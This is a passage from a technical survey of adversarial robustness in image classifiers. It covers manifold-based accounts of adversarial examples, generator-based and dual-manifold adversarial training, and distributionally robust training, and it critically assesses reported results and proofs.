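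On this view, an attack can turn a picture of a cat into "guacamole" without making it look any greener because it moves the picture into a huge region of unnatural images that the network happens to label that way, rather than towards real pictures of guacamole. Adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary, so the boundary has to bend more sharply between neighbouring examples, which can reduce accuracy on unperturbed images.

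The model works well in two and three dimensions, where Shamir and colleagues could draw the boundary and watch it approach the data. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. It dropped in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts. But the gradients on real images were only about as perpendicular to the manifold as random directions, so they don't help distinguish this model from one in which the network is no more sensitive to off-manifold directions than to others. Shamir and colleagues leave open why the same adversarial example often fools several different networks.

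### Errors on the manifold itself

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold. Their experiment, often called Adversarial Spheres, used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million random points to tell which sphere a point came from, and it made no errors when tested on another 20 million.

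They then ran PGD from random starting points, rescaling the input after every step to keep it on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network therefore had errors close to typical points, even though random sampling had practically no chance of finding one.

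Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this dataset. Let μ be the fraction of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and let *d* be the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In *n* dimensions, *d* can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, a classifier with an error rate of 1% has an average distance of at most about 0.10. Raising that limit to 0.21 requires an error rate of one in a million.

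The proof places all the errors in a single round cap at one pole, the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from all other points. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap that contains only 1% of the surface starts just 0.10 above the equator, and most points are close to the cap. This limits how far errors can be from most points, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came near the limit despite having very different architectures.

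Xiong and colleagues describe similar results based on this phenomenon, called concentration of measure. The results concern how much of the distribution lies within ε of the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. When the data spread out widely in many dimensions, most of the distribution is close to even a small set of such inputs.

This probably doesn't explain the adversarial examples of image classifiers. The inner sphere has 499 dimensions, far more than Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10. In 20 dimensions, the same formula would allow an average distance of roughly 0.5 at a 1% error rate. Gilmer and colleagues also found that their attack stopped finding errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

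For MNIST, they constructed an artificial set of errors that contains 1% of the images, yet the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the set is 6.59. Any upper limit on this distance that holds for all classifiers on MNIST must therefore be at least 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone does not force errors to be that close. They conclude that networks could become more robust on MNIST without first becoming more accurate.

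### Can concentrated data escape these limits?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give a more general reason to doubt that such limits apply to images. They call a distribution concentrated if nearly all of it lies in a tiny part of the input space. (This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which is strongest when the data are spread out.) More precisely, a set *S* must contain at least 1 − δ of the distribution while its volume satisfies

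$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\epsilon}$$

where *n* is the number of input dimensions, ε is the attack limit and *C* is a constant. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, on data scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, the exponential factor is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this sense. An input is safe from an ℓ2 attack of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that receives its label. Shrinking a high-dimensional region by ε on all sides removes nearly all of its volume, so the safe inputs must fit into the tiny remainder. If people are robust classifiers of natural images, then natural images must be concentrated.

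The reverse doesn't follow, since two classes could be concentrated in the same place, so Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Each class *k* must have a set *S*ₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of the class, and at most a fraction γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier that makes errors under attack on at most δ + γ of the data. It gives label *k* to every point within ε of *S*ₖ, except where these regions overlap.

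They use this result to answer a bound from later work on data spread over a sphere. According to that bound, an attacker can fool any classifier on a randomly chosen member of the smaller class with probability at least

$$1-\alpha\beta\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\epsilon^2\right)$$

Here α is the class's highest density and β depends only on the dimension. Pal and colleagues construct an example in which one class lies within 0.1 of a single point, with density that grows without limit towards that point, while the other class covers the rest of the sphere. Since α is infinite, the bound is vacuous, and a flat cut through the sphere gives a robust classifier. An attack of size 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class to the cut, and in high dimensions almost none of the second.

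These results concern whether a robust classifier exists, but training may not find one even when it does. For example, the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have no volume and are 0.3 apart, so they meet the conditions of Pal and colleagues for any ε below 0.15. A boundary at radius 1.15 would be robust, yet the trained network had errors near most points. Gilmer and colleagues found a classifier without errors by using a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid and giving it unlimited training data. When they limited the data to a million points, the network had adversarial examples again.

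Pal and colleagues also use the structure of the data directly to build a classifier for classes that lie near flat, low-dimensional subspaces. They prove that its predicted label cannot change within a region around each input. On MNIST, these regions include some perturbations that randomised smoothing, a common method for proving robustness, cannot cover, but miss others that it does cover.

### Searching along the manifold for mistakes

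Stutz and colleagues also looked for errors on the manifold, and their results give the clearest indication of what training on such errors achieves. Instead of changing pixels, their attack changes the code *z* from which a decoder produces the image:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta$$

Here *f* is the classifier and ζ is the change to the code. No entry of ζ may exceed η. On FONTS, the decoder is the program that draws the letters. For the other datasets, Stutz and colleagues trained generative models with ten-dimensional latent spaces. With η = 0.3, the attack produced meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

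A small change to the code can change the image a lot, so the attack needs a rule to ensure that the true label stays the same. Stutz and colleagues count a changed image $\tilde{x}$ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if

$$f(\tilde{x})\ne y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for every } y'\ne y$$

A perturbed input counts as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong while the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Suppose every input of one class is 0 and every input of another is 0.1. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 0.1, it now belongs to the second class, and a classifier that changes its answer is correct.

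Nobody can calculate *p* for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class and assumed that its outputs belong to that class. They also tried a single model for all classes with η reduced to 0.1. Some of the images still crossed into another class, and training on them slightly reduced accuracy.

To compare the two kinds of robustness, they trained five networks at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test errors became rarer and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. This held for FONTS, EMNIST and, less clearly, Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed, except against adversarially trained networks. Against one simple type of network, it stayed close to 100% whatever the test error was.

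Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new natural inputs correctly. This is partly true by definition, since a misclassified image that could occur naturally is an ordinary error. But a model that rarely errs on random inputs can still be vulnerable to a deliberate search for errors. In the spheres experiment, the model misclassified fewer than one in ten million random points, yet the on-manifold attack regularly found errors near its starting points. The close match between on-manifold robustness and generalisation that Stutz and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the manifold having few dimensions.

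They then trained networks on the images that the attack found:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta);\,w),\,y_n\big)$$

The sum runs over the *N* training images, and *w* is the network's weights. In practice, half of each training batch was unaltered images. On FONTS, this on-manifold adversarial training clearly improved accuracy on new images, especially when training images were few. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST, where the generative models were less exact, and it mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Training on the worst shifts, rotations and similar transformations of the original images restored the benefit, which suggests that the poor generative models caused the loss.

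On-manifold training did not make the networks more robust to ordinary pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues found that adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Standard adversarial training gives the network more to learn, because the network must also resist noise patterns that never occur in natural images. On FONTS, this method needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to reach the accuracy of ordinary training.

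These experiments used small images, and the results for real data depend on imperfect generative models. Still, they suggest that training only on adversarial examples that lie on the manifold improves accuracy, but that a network must train on examples off the manifold to resist ordinary attacks.

### Splitting the risk into two parts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, formalize this distinction. Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker can make the classifier wrong on a random natural input. They define normal adversarial risk, where the attacker may move the input only perpendicular to the manifold, and in-manifold adversarial risk, where the attacker must keep the input on it. They then use these two risks to prove upper and lower bounds on the ordinary adversarial risk.

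The ordinary risk can't be smaller than either part, because an attacker who may move in any direction can also choose a direction normal to the manifold or one within it. The upper bound is harder because an attacker can combine the two. Zhang and colleagues show that the ordinary risk can be above zero even when both parts are zero.

For example, suppose natural inputs are spread evenly along a horizontal line of length 1 in the plane, the attack limit is 0.1, and the classifier is wrong only on ten infinitely thin vertical spikes, spaced 0.1 apart. Each spike starts 0.05 above the line and ends 0.1 above it. Moving along the line never reaches a spike, and moving straight up reaches one only from ten exact positions, which a random input has zero probability of occupying. Both parts of the risk are therefore zero. But every input is within 0.05 of a spike horizontally, so a diagonal step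 of at most about 0.071 reaches one, which makes the ordinary risk 1.

Infinitely thin spikes are unrealistic, but spikes with a width of 0.001 would give a normal risk of only 1% while the ordinary risk stayed at 100%. A defence that passes tests in purely normal and purely on-manifold directions may therefore fail against an attack that combines them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reducing the normal risk alone could make a classifier more robust. This is plausible because there are so many normal directions, but the spikes show that it isn't guaranteed.

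### Explanations that don't start from the manifold

Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but networks use them because they improve accuracy. Shamir and colleagues describe a two-class version of the experiment behind this idea. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures of, say, cats and guacamole, and used it to turn every training picture into an adversarial example of the other class. They then trained a new network on these pictures with the wrong labels, so slightly altered cats were labelled "guacamole" and slightly altered guacamole was labelled "cat". The new network still classified many ordinary test pictures correctly.

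One explanation is that the perturbations contained patterns that really do predict the other class. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric alternative, in which the perturbations push all the cats to one side of the manifold and all the guacamole to the other. When the new network separates these shifted pictures by their wrong labels, it ends up with almost the same boundary as the first network. The experiment is therefore consistent with both explanations, which Shamir and colleagues consider complementary.

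Fragile patterns that help predict the labels of natural images have to vary among those images, so they must have some component along the manifold. Equating them with off-manifold directions therefore can't be exactly right. An example from Li and colleagues reconciles the two views. Their data lie on a surface with small waves, where the crests belong to one class and the troughs to the other. Height predicts the label perfectly, but a tiny vertical push can change the predicted label, and the vertical direction is almost perpendicular to the overall surface. If images are like this, making a network ignore the small-scale directions will reduce its accuracy somewhat. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the error rate rose from 5.9% to 16.5%, although part of the increase may come from testing on images that still contained the removed detail.

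Another explanation concerns the network's internal representation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting these directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. If feature *i* overlaps a target feature by *c*ᵢ and an attacker increases it by δᵢ, the apparent strength of the target changes by

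$$\sum_i c_i\,\delta_i$$

Ordinary inputs activate few features, so the sum of their overlaps with the target stays small and the network can learn to suppress it. An attacker can change many features at once and choose the changes so that their effects on the target add up. The resulting perturbation looks like noise because the features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

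Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks used more superposition and, with a few exceptions, were more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features in an ordinary network overlapped about twice as much as in a robust one.

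Their evidence from a real image classifier is weaker because nobody knows how to control its superposition directly. They applied sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity using a small number of features, to networks trained against attacks of different strengths. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. This fits the hypothesis that robust networks use less superposition, but reconstruction accuracy is an indirect measure of superposition, and the experiment doesn't show that reducing superposition would make a real classifier robust.

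Superposition could also partly explain why off-manifold attacks work. When only a tenth of the features are active at a time, the inputs to the small networks lie on a collection of low-dimensional surfaces, one for each combination of active features. An attacker who activates many more features at once moves the input off those surfaces. The remedy may still differ, since a defence based on superposition would change how the network stores features and would not need a model of natural images.

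## Can a generative model supply better training perturbations?

A small change to a generative model's latent code usually produces another natural-looking image, so the model can suggest training images that a search through pixel values would not find. As the previous section described, Stutz and colleagues trained on such images and gained accuracy but no robustness to pixel attacks. Later methods try to get both, and most follow the same recipe:

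1. Train a generator *G* on the training images, then freeze it.
2. For each training image *x* with label *y*, find a code *z* whose decoded image *G*(*z*) is close to *x*. A second network, called an encoder, can do this in one pass, or gradient descent can adjust *z* until the images match.
3. Run PGD on the code instead of the pixels. Each step changes *z* in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the decoded image, while keeping the total change λ within a limit η.
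4. Decode *z* + λ and update the classifier on the resulting image, using the original label *y*.

After training, the classifier receives images directly, without the generator. The method depends on the generator reproducing *x* well and on the label still applying to the decoded image.

### Searching for pairs of similar images

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, drop the training image from the search. They look for any two codes whose images are close together but receive different outputs from the classifier *f*:

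$$\max_{z,\,z'}\; L\big(f(G(z)),\,f(G(z'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2r+2\epsilon$$

Here *L* measures how much the two outputs differ, ε is the attack limit, and *r* is the largest distance from a real image to the closest image the generator can produce. The search has only as many dimensions as the two codes, and it can explore the gaps between training examples.

The limit 2*r* + 2ε comes from adding up distances. Suppose an attacker moves a real image *x* by at most ε to *x*′. Some generated image lies within *r* of *x*, so the generated image closest to *x*′ is at most *r* + ε away from it. The two generated images are therefore at most *r* + ε + (*r* + ε) = 2*r* + 2ε apart. Jalal and colleagues conclude that a classifier that gives consistent outputs on all pairs of generated images within this limit is also safe on real images.

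This conclusion doesn't follow, because the classifier's outputs on the generated images may differ from its outputs on *x* and *x*′. In the earlier example of two circles with radii 1 and 3, a perfect generator produces exactly the points on the circles, so *r* is 0. A classifier with its boundary at radius 1.05 gives the same label to every point on the inner circle, so the search finds no inconsistent pairs. An attacker can still change the label by moving a point on the inner circle outward by 0.06. The argument works for a classifier that first replaces each input with the closest generated image, the setting for which Jalal and colleagues originally designed the search.

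They combine the search with ordinary adversarial training, which supplies off-manifold perturbations. They start with an MNIST network trained against PGD at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5. They find 50 pairs, take one gradient step that brings the network's outputs on each pair closer together, and run five more passes of ordinary adversarial training. They repeat this cycle about ten times. The table shows robust accuracy on real test images.

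| Attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | With latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 limit 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| ℓ2 limit 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| ℓ2 limit 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| ℓ2 limit 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

The improvement from 91.88% to 96.26% would be large if it held up, but it was measured only with PGD. When the limit rose from 1.5 to 2.5, which was larger than any of the three networks had trained at, the network trained with pairs lost only one percentage point, while the other two lost 14 and 22. A drop this small can mean that PGD is failing because of gradient masking, so the true robust accuracy could be well below 96%. An attack that uses no gradients would have been a useful check.

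It's also unclear how much the pairs contribute. The procedure uses only about 500 of them in total, and their loss has a weight of 0.01. Jalal and colleagues observe that ordinary adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set while robust accuracy on test images stays near 90%. They suggest that the pairs push the network away from this solution, so that further training finds a better one. If that is right, a random change to the network's weights might have the same effect, but their results don't include that comparison.

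### A dataset with a known manifold

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, removed generator error by changing the data. They trained StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. A GAN is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They replaced each photograph with the closest match StyleGAN could produce, measured by both pixel differences and perceived similarity. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images. Each image has an exact latent code, so the manifold is known, but it is StyleGAN's manifold and only approximates that of real photographs.

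Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds a pixel attack and a latent attack in one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i)+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta}L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\Big\}$$

The pixel limit ε was 4/255 and the latent limit η was 0.02. The table compares this method with training on either kind of perturbation alone.

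| Training | Unaltered images | PGD on pixels, 50 steps | PGD on latent codes, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel perturbations | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent perturbations | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Even though the manifold was known exactly, latent training alone gave almost no protection against pixel attacks, as the circle example predicts. Training on both kinds of perturbation kept most of the accuracy gained from the latent images but lowered accuracy against pixel PGD by one percentage point. The drop was about two points when Lin and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all three of their pixel attacks.

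*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found much the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Latent training alone gave a robust accuracy of 3.21% against pixel PGD. Compared with pixel training, training on both raised robust accuracy against latent attacks from 8.51% to 28.54% but barely changed it against pixel PGD (from 50.18% to 49.77%). Here, however, latent training lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.80% to 78.93%, perhaps because the generator was less faithful than the one that defines OM-ImageNet.

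Lin and colleagues also tested seven attacks that neither part of the training had used, including adversarially chosen fog, snow and elastic distortion. The dual method did better than pixel training on all of them. Robust accuracy rose from 19.76% to 31.78% against fog and from 41.98% to 51.36% against ℓ2 perturbations, but only from 50.43% to 51.61% against Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes. Most of these gains also appeared on the original photographs, which do not lie on StyleGAN's manifold. There, robust accuracy rose from 23.28% to 36.25% against fog but fell from 37.32% to 34.63% against pixel PGD.

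The benefit was less consistent with TRADES as the pixel part. Adding latent perturbations to TRADES raised accuracy against fog from 18.14% to 30.64%, but lowered it slightly against snow and Gabor noise, and from 46.06% to 42.57% against pixel PGD. The experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from the manifold. The dual method trains on two adversarial examples per image, while pixel training uses one, and another source of varied images might have helped as much.

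### The cost of an imperfect generator

Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, tested the dual method on CIFAR-10, where a GAN could reproduce the images only roughly. They also proposed perturbing the code and the pixels of a single image together:

$$x' = G\big(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda\big)+\delta$$

This formula needs a generator that can run backwards. The experiments used a normalising flow, a network built entirely from invertible steps, so it recovers every image exactly. The table shows some of the results. The pixel limit in training is 8/255 unless stated otherwise, and none of the networks trained on the elastic distortion attack.

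| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbations | 84.15% | 44.71% | 45.16% |
| Pixel perturbations, limit 16/255 | 68.91% | 47.32% | 47.09% |
| Pixel perturbations and blended images | 86.45% | 41.27% | 59.09% |
| Dual method, GAN | 82.77% | 34.08% | 56.72% |
| Joint perturbation, GAN | 76.43% | 43.10% | 39.35% |
| Joint perturbation, flow | 82.75% | 47.47% | 59.67% |
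| TRADES | 82.86% | 48.87% | 54.73% |
| TRADES with joint perturbation, flow | 82.70% | 49.10% | 58.66% |

With the inexact GAN, the dual method was more than ten percentage points worse than pixel training under AutoAttack, but only five points worse under twenty steps of PGD. Lin and colleagues tested their networks with PGD and similar attacks but not AutoAttack, so the small loss they reported on OM-ImageNet may understate the true loss.

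The two joint-perturbation rows suggest that generator error reduces robustness, since replacing the GAN with the flow raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.10% to 47.47%. Lau and colleagues attribute this gain to the flow's exact reconstructions. But a flow's code has as many dimensions as the image, and every arrangement of 3,072 pixel values has a code, including pure static. So changing the code does not necessarily keep the image on a low-dimensional surface. The flow may help simply because it preserves detail and provides a different way to measure distance between images.

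A larger total perturbation could also explain some of the gain. Pixel training at 16/255 reached nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack as the joint method, but it lost about 14 points on unaltered images. Lau and colleagues did not try limits between 8/255 and 16/255, which might have given a closer match. TRADES, which uses no generator, was more robust under AutoAttack than the joint method, and adding the flow to TRADES gained only 0.23 points.

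The improvement against unfamiliar attacks did carry over to CIFAR-10, even with the poor GAN. Of the main methods compared, the dual method had the highest accuracy against both ℓ2 perturbations and an attack based on JPEG compression. But some of this kind of benefit doesn't require a generator. Adversarial training on blends of two training images did better than the dual method against elastic distortion, and better than plain pixel training against all three unfamiliar attacks.

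Generators can also get the overall shape of the data wrong. Most generators apply a continuous function to a connected space of codes, so their images form a single connected set. If real digits lie on ten separate surfaces, the generator must also produce images between them that are not quite any digit. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) calls this a topological mismatch and shows that it can harm defences that rely on a generator.

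This matters particularly for the search for pairs. One can gradually change a generated 3 into a generated 8, and any classifier that tells them apart must switch its answer somewhere along the way. So the search can always find a pair on either side of the switch, however good the classifier is. Forcing the two outputs to agree everywhere would make the classifier give every input the same answer. Jalal and colleagues did find that too many pairs could reduce an MNIST classifier to random guessing, although they blame overfitting to the generator's artefacts.

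Generator error matters less when the task is to recognise generated images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains a detector of AI-generated images on examples produced by changing an image generator's initial latent noise. Every resulting image is AI-generated, so its label can't be wrong. These examples improved the detector's generalisation much more than pixel attacks did. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that latent training mainly improves generalisation, but the comparison doesn't measure robustness to attack.

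### How far a latent change can safely go

Unlike the small pixel limit, a limit on the latent code does not ensure that the original label still applies. Xiao and colleagues use generators that take the label as an input, much as Stutz and colleagues train a separate generator for each class. Xiao and colleagues also choose the latent limit based on the quality of the resulting images. This is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on the generator having learned the boundaries between classes.

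The search for pairs does not need labels, but it has a similar weakness. Jalal and colleagues also applied it to a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of celebrities' faces. The faces it found tended to combine features of both classes, and the two faces in a pair often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair. After training, the share of pairs with different predicted labels fell from 57% to 22%. Low confidence is a good outcome for an ambiguous face, but when two faces differ in the feature that should decide the answer, making the outputs agree teaches the classifier to ignore useful evidence. Jalal and colleagues did not report robust accuracy on real photographs for this classifier.

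Shamir and colleagues also found that on-manifold perturbations tend to be visually meaningful. Their on-manifold attack on a CIFAR-10 picture of a plane visibly changed the picture as it pushed the classifier towards "bird". Since on-manifold attacks need larger perturbations than unrestricted ones, anyone who uses them in training has to choose how large the perturbations can be.

If a generative model's perturbations stay inside the usual epsilon-ball, they add nothing to an exact pixel search, which already covers every image there. Xiao and colleagues tried this version by limiting perturbations to the directions in which each class's training images vary most, and to the same distance as in ordinary adversarial training. It did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

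Perturbations that go beyond the ball can teach the network something new, which may be why the dual method does better against fog and other large distortions. But they can also change the correct label, because they exceed the small pixel limit that would prevent this. A more accurate generator reduces this risk. Nearly every direction still leads off the manifold, though, which is why every successful method in this section also trains on pixel perturbations.

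### Penalising distance from the manifold

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, whose method is called MCAT, uses generators differently. The attack still changes pixels within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the generators only influence which perturbation it chooses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,d_y(x+\delta)\Big]$$

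Here λ is the weight of a penalty, not a change to a latent code as before. *d*ᵧ measures how far the perturbed image's internal representation is from anything that the generator for class *y* can produce. The penalty steers the attack towards perturbations that still look like class *y* to the network. The idea is that with few examples of a class, an unrestricted attack moves into regions that the data don't cover. MCAT also pushes the final-layer weights for different classes towards equal angles, so that common classes don't dominate rare ones.

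The table shows results on a version of CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

| Training | AutoAttack, all classes | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| With manifold penalty | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| With equal angles | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| Full MCAT | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The manifold penalty alone adds 1.7 points overall and 3.7 points on rare classes. The full method gains 8.7 points, almost twice the sum of the two separate gains. The paper does not explain why the parts reinforce each other so strongly. An appendix reports 31.5% for the full method at the same degree of imbalance, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

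Another doubt is that the formula for training the generators draws the code and the training image independently. It minimises the average squared distance between a generator's output and the image's representation. Since the code carries no information about the image, the generator does this best by ignoring the code and always producing the class average. If the experiments followed this formula exactly, each "manifold" would shrink towards a single point, and the penalty would mostly pull representations towards the centre of their class. That might well help rare classes, but it would use almost no information about the shape of the data.

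The paper also states a theorem that the robust risk is at most the MCAT training risk plus a term proportional to 1/λ. The proof splits the robust risk into one part from attacks that end near the manifold and another from attacks that end far from it. It bounds the second part by ρ*L*ₘₐₓ, where *L*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible loss and ρ is close to zero, on the grounds that regions far from the manifold carry very little probability.

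This step would be valid if perturbed images were random samples from the data distribution, but an attacker chooses them. The risk therefore depends on how many natural inputs have a damaging point nearby, however rarely that point would occur in nature. In the circle example with a boundary at radius 1.05, natural data never leave the circles, so ρ is 0. But an attacker with a limit of 0.1 can push every point on the inner circle across the boundary. The off-manifold part of the risk for that class is then as large as it can be, so the proof fails.

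The sign of the penalty is also wrong in the proof. Training subtracts λ*d*ᵧ from the loss, whereas the proof adds it. Adding it makes the bound trivially true, since this can only increase the quantity that the attack maximises, but it describes an attack that gets a reward for leaving the manifold. With the sign that training uses, and with δ* as the perturbation that does the most damage to the classifier, one can show only that

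$$R_{\text{robust}}\;\le\;R_{\text{MCAT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_y(x+\delta^{*})\big]$$

For a fixed classifier, the last term *grows* with λ. The circle example shows that the stated theorem is false for the actual training objective. If λ is large enough, the penalty for leaving the circle exceeds the gain, so the training attack stays on the circle and finds no errors. The training risk is then zero and 1/λ can be arbitrarily small, but a real attacker still succeeds against every point on the inner circle.

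The AutoAttack results don't depend on this theorem. In the experiments λ was only 0.1, so the training attack may have stayed close to ordinary PGD. A mild bias toward plausible representations could still be useful when examples are scarce.

### Training with an autoencoder in front

In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) place an autoencoder *M* in front of the classifier *f* and keep it there after training. They first train *M* to reproduce unaltered images, expecting it to pull perturbed images back towards the manifold. They then run adversarial training on the combination, searching for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss of *f*(*M*(*x* + δ)) and updating only *f*.

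On CIFAR-10, this raised the reported accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.45% to 82.20%. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 82.34%, so AutoAttack had almost no effect. The single-step fast gradient sign method did more damage, reducing accuracy to 79.21%. AutoAttack runs four strong attacks in sequence and should do at least as much damage as a single step, which suggests that it was not working properly against the full system.

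The likely reason, which Li, Yin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the defence requires the attacker not to know about the autoencoder. They say an attack on the autoencoder and classifier together would significantly weaken it. To make the autoencoder harder to discover, they propose adding decoys with random weights and keeping spares that can replace the one in use. These measures still rely on secrecy, so the robustness would not survive an adaptive attack.

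Their own tests with transferred attacks already give a much lower figure. They created adversarial examples against a separate network, using no information about the defended one, and then tried them on the defended network. PGD examples reduced its accuracy to 61.13%, compared with 61.27% for the same classifier trained without an autoencoder. AutoAttack examples reduced it to 63.96%, compared with 61.94% without the autoencoder. The autoencoder therefore made little difference in this test, and the defence's robust accuracy can be no higher than about 61%.

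The autoencoder also seems too small to model the distribution of images. For CIFAR-10 it has three layers, each with three small filters, or about 250 parameters in total. That is enough to blur or recolour an image slightly, but far too few to describe what natural photographs look like. Every layer is differentiable, and training already computes the gradients an attack would need, so an attacker who knew about the autoencoder could run PGD through the whole system without any special technique.

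## Can training compare whole distributions instead of single examples?

Adversarial training can also treat the training data as a single distribution. The attacker may then shift the whole distribution, or choose perturbations that most change how the network represents it. Two methods of the second kind, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Training with Latent Distribution, at first seemed far more robust on CIFAR-10 than ordinary adversarial training. Stronger attacks later showed that both were less robust than they had seemed.

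### One budget for all the data

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst distribution near the data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]$$

Here $P_0$ is the data distribution, *Z* is an input together with its label, ℓ is the loss, and ρ is the attacker's budget. The Wasserstein distance $W_c$ is the minimum total cost of turning one distribution into another, where *c*(*z*, *z*₀) is the cost of moving one unit of probability from *z*₀ to *z*. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the attacker can only change inputs.

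Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which moving an input by up to ε has zero cost and moving it any further has infinite cost. Every input must then stay within its ε-ball, so the attacker's best plan is to move each one to the worst point in its ball. If the cost instead rises steadily with distance, the attacker can leave some inputs alone and move the vulnerable ones further, because ρ limits only the average cost.

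For example, suppose the data consist of two equally common inputs, at distances 2 and 4 from the decision boundary, and an input counts as misclassified once it reaches the boundary. If the attacker can move each input by at most 1, both are safe. If only the average distance moved is limited to 1, the attacker can move the first input by 2 and leave the second where it is, so half the data are misclassified.

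Sinha and colleagues typically use the *squared* distance, which penalizes long moves more heavily. Moving the first input to the boundary now gives a squared distance of 4, or 2 when averaged over the data, which exceeds the limit of 1. But the attacker can stay within the limit by moving only half of that input's probability, so a quarter of the data are misclassified. In a large dataset, this would mean moving half of the inputs that lie at distance 2.

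An attacker who may perturb inputs by ρ on average is at least as strong as one limited to ρ on each input, so a defence against the first also works against the second. But an average doesn't limit any single perturbation, so an attacker who concentrates the changes on a few images may turn them into pictures of something else.

### From a budget to a price

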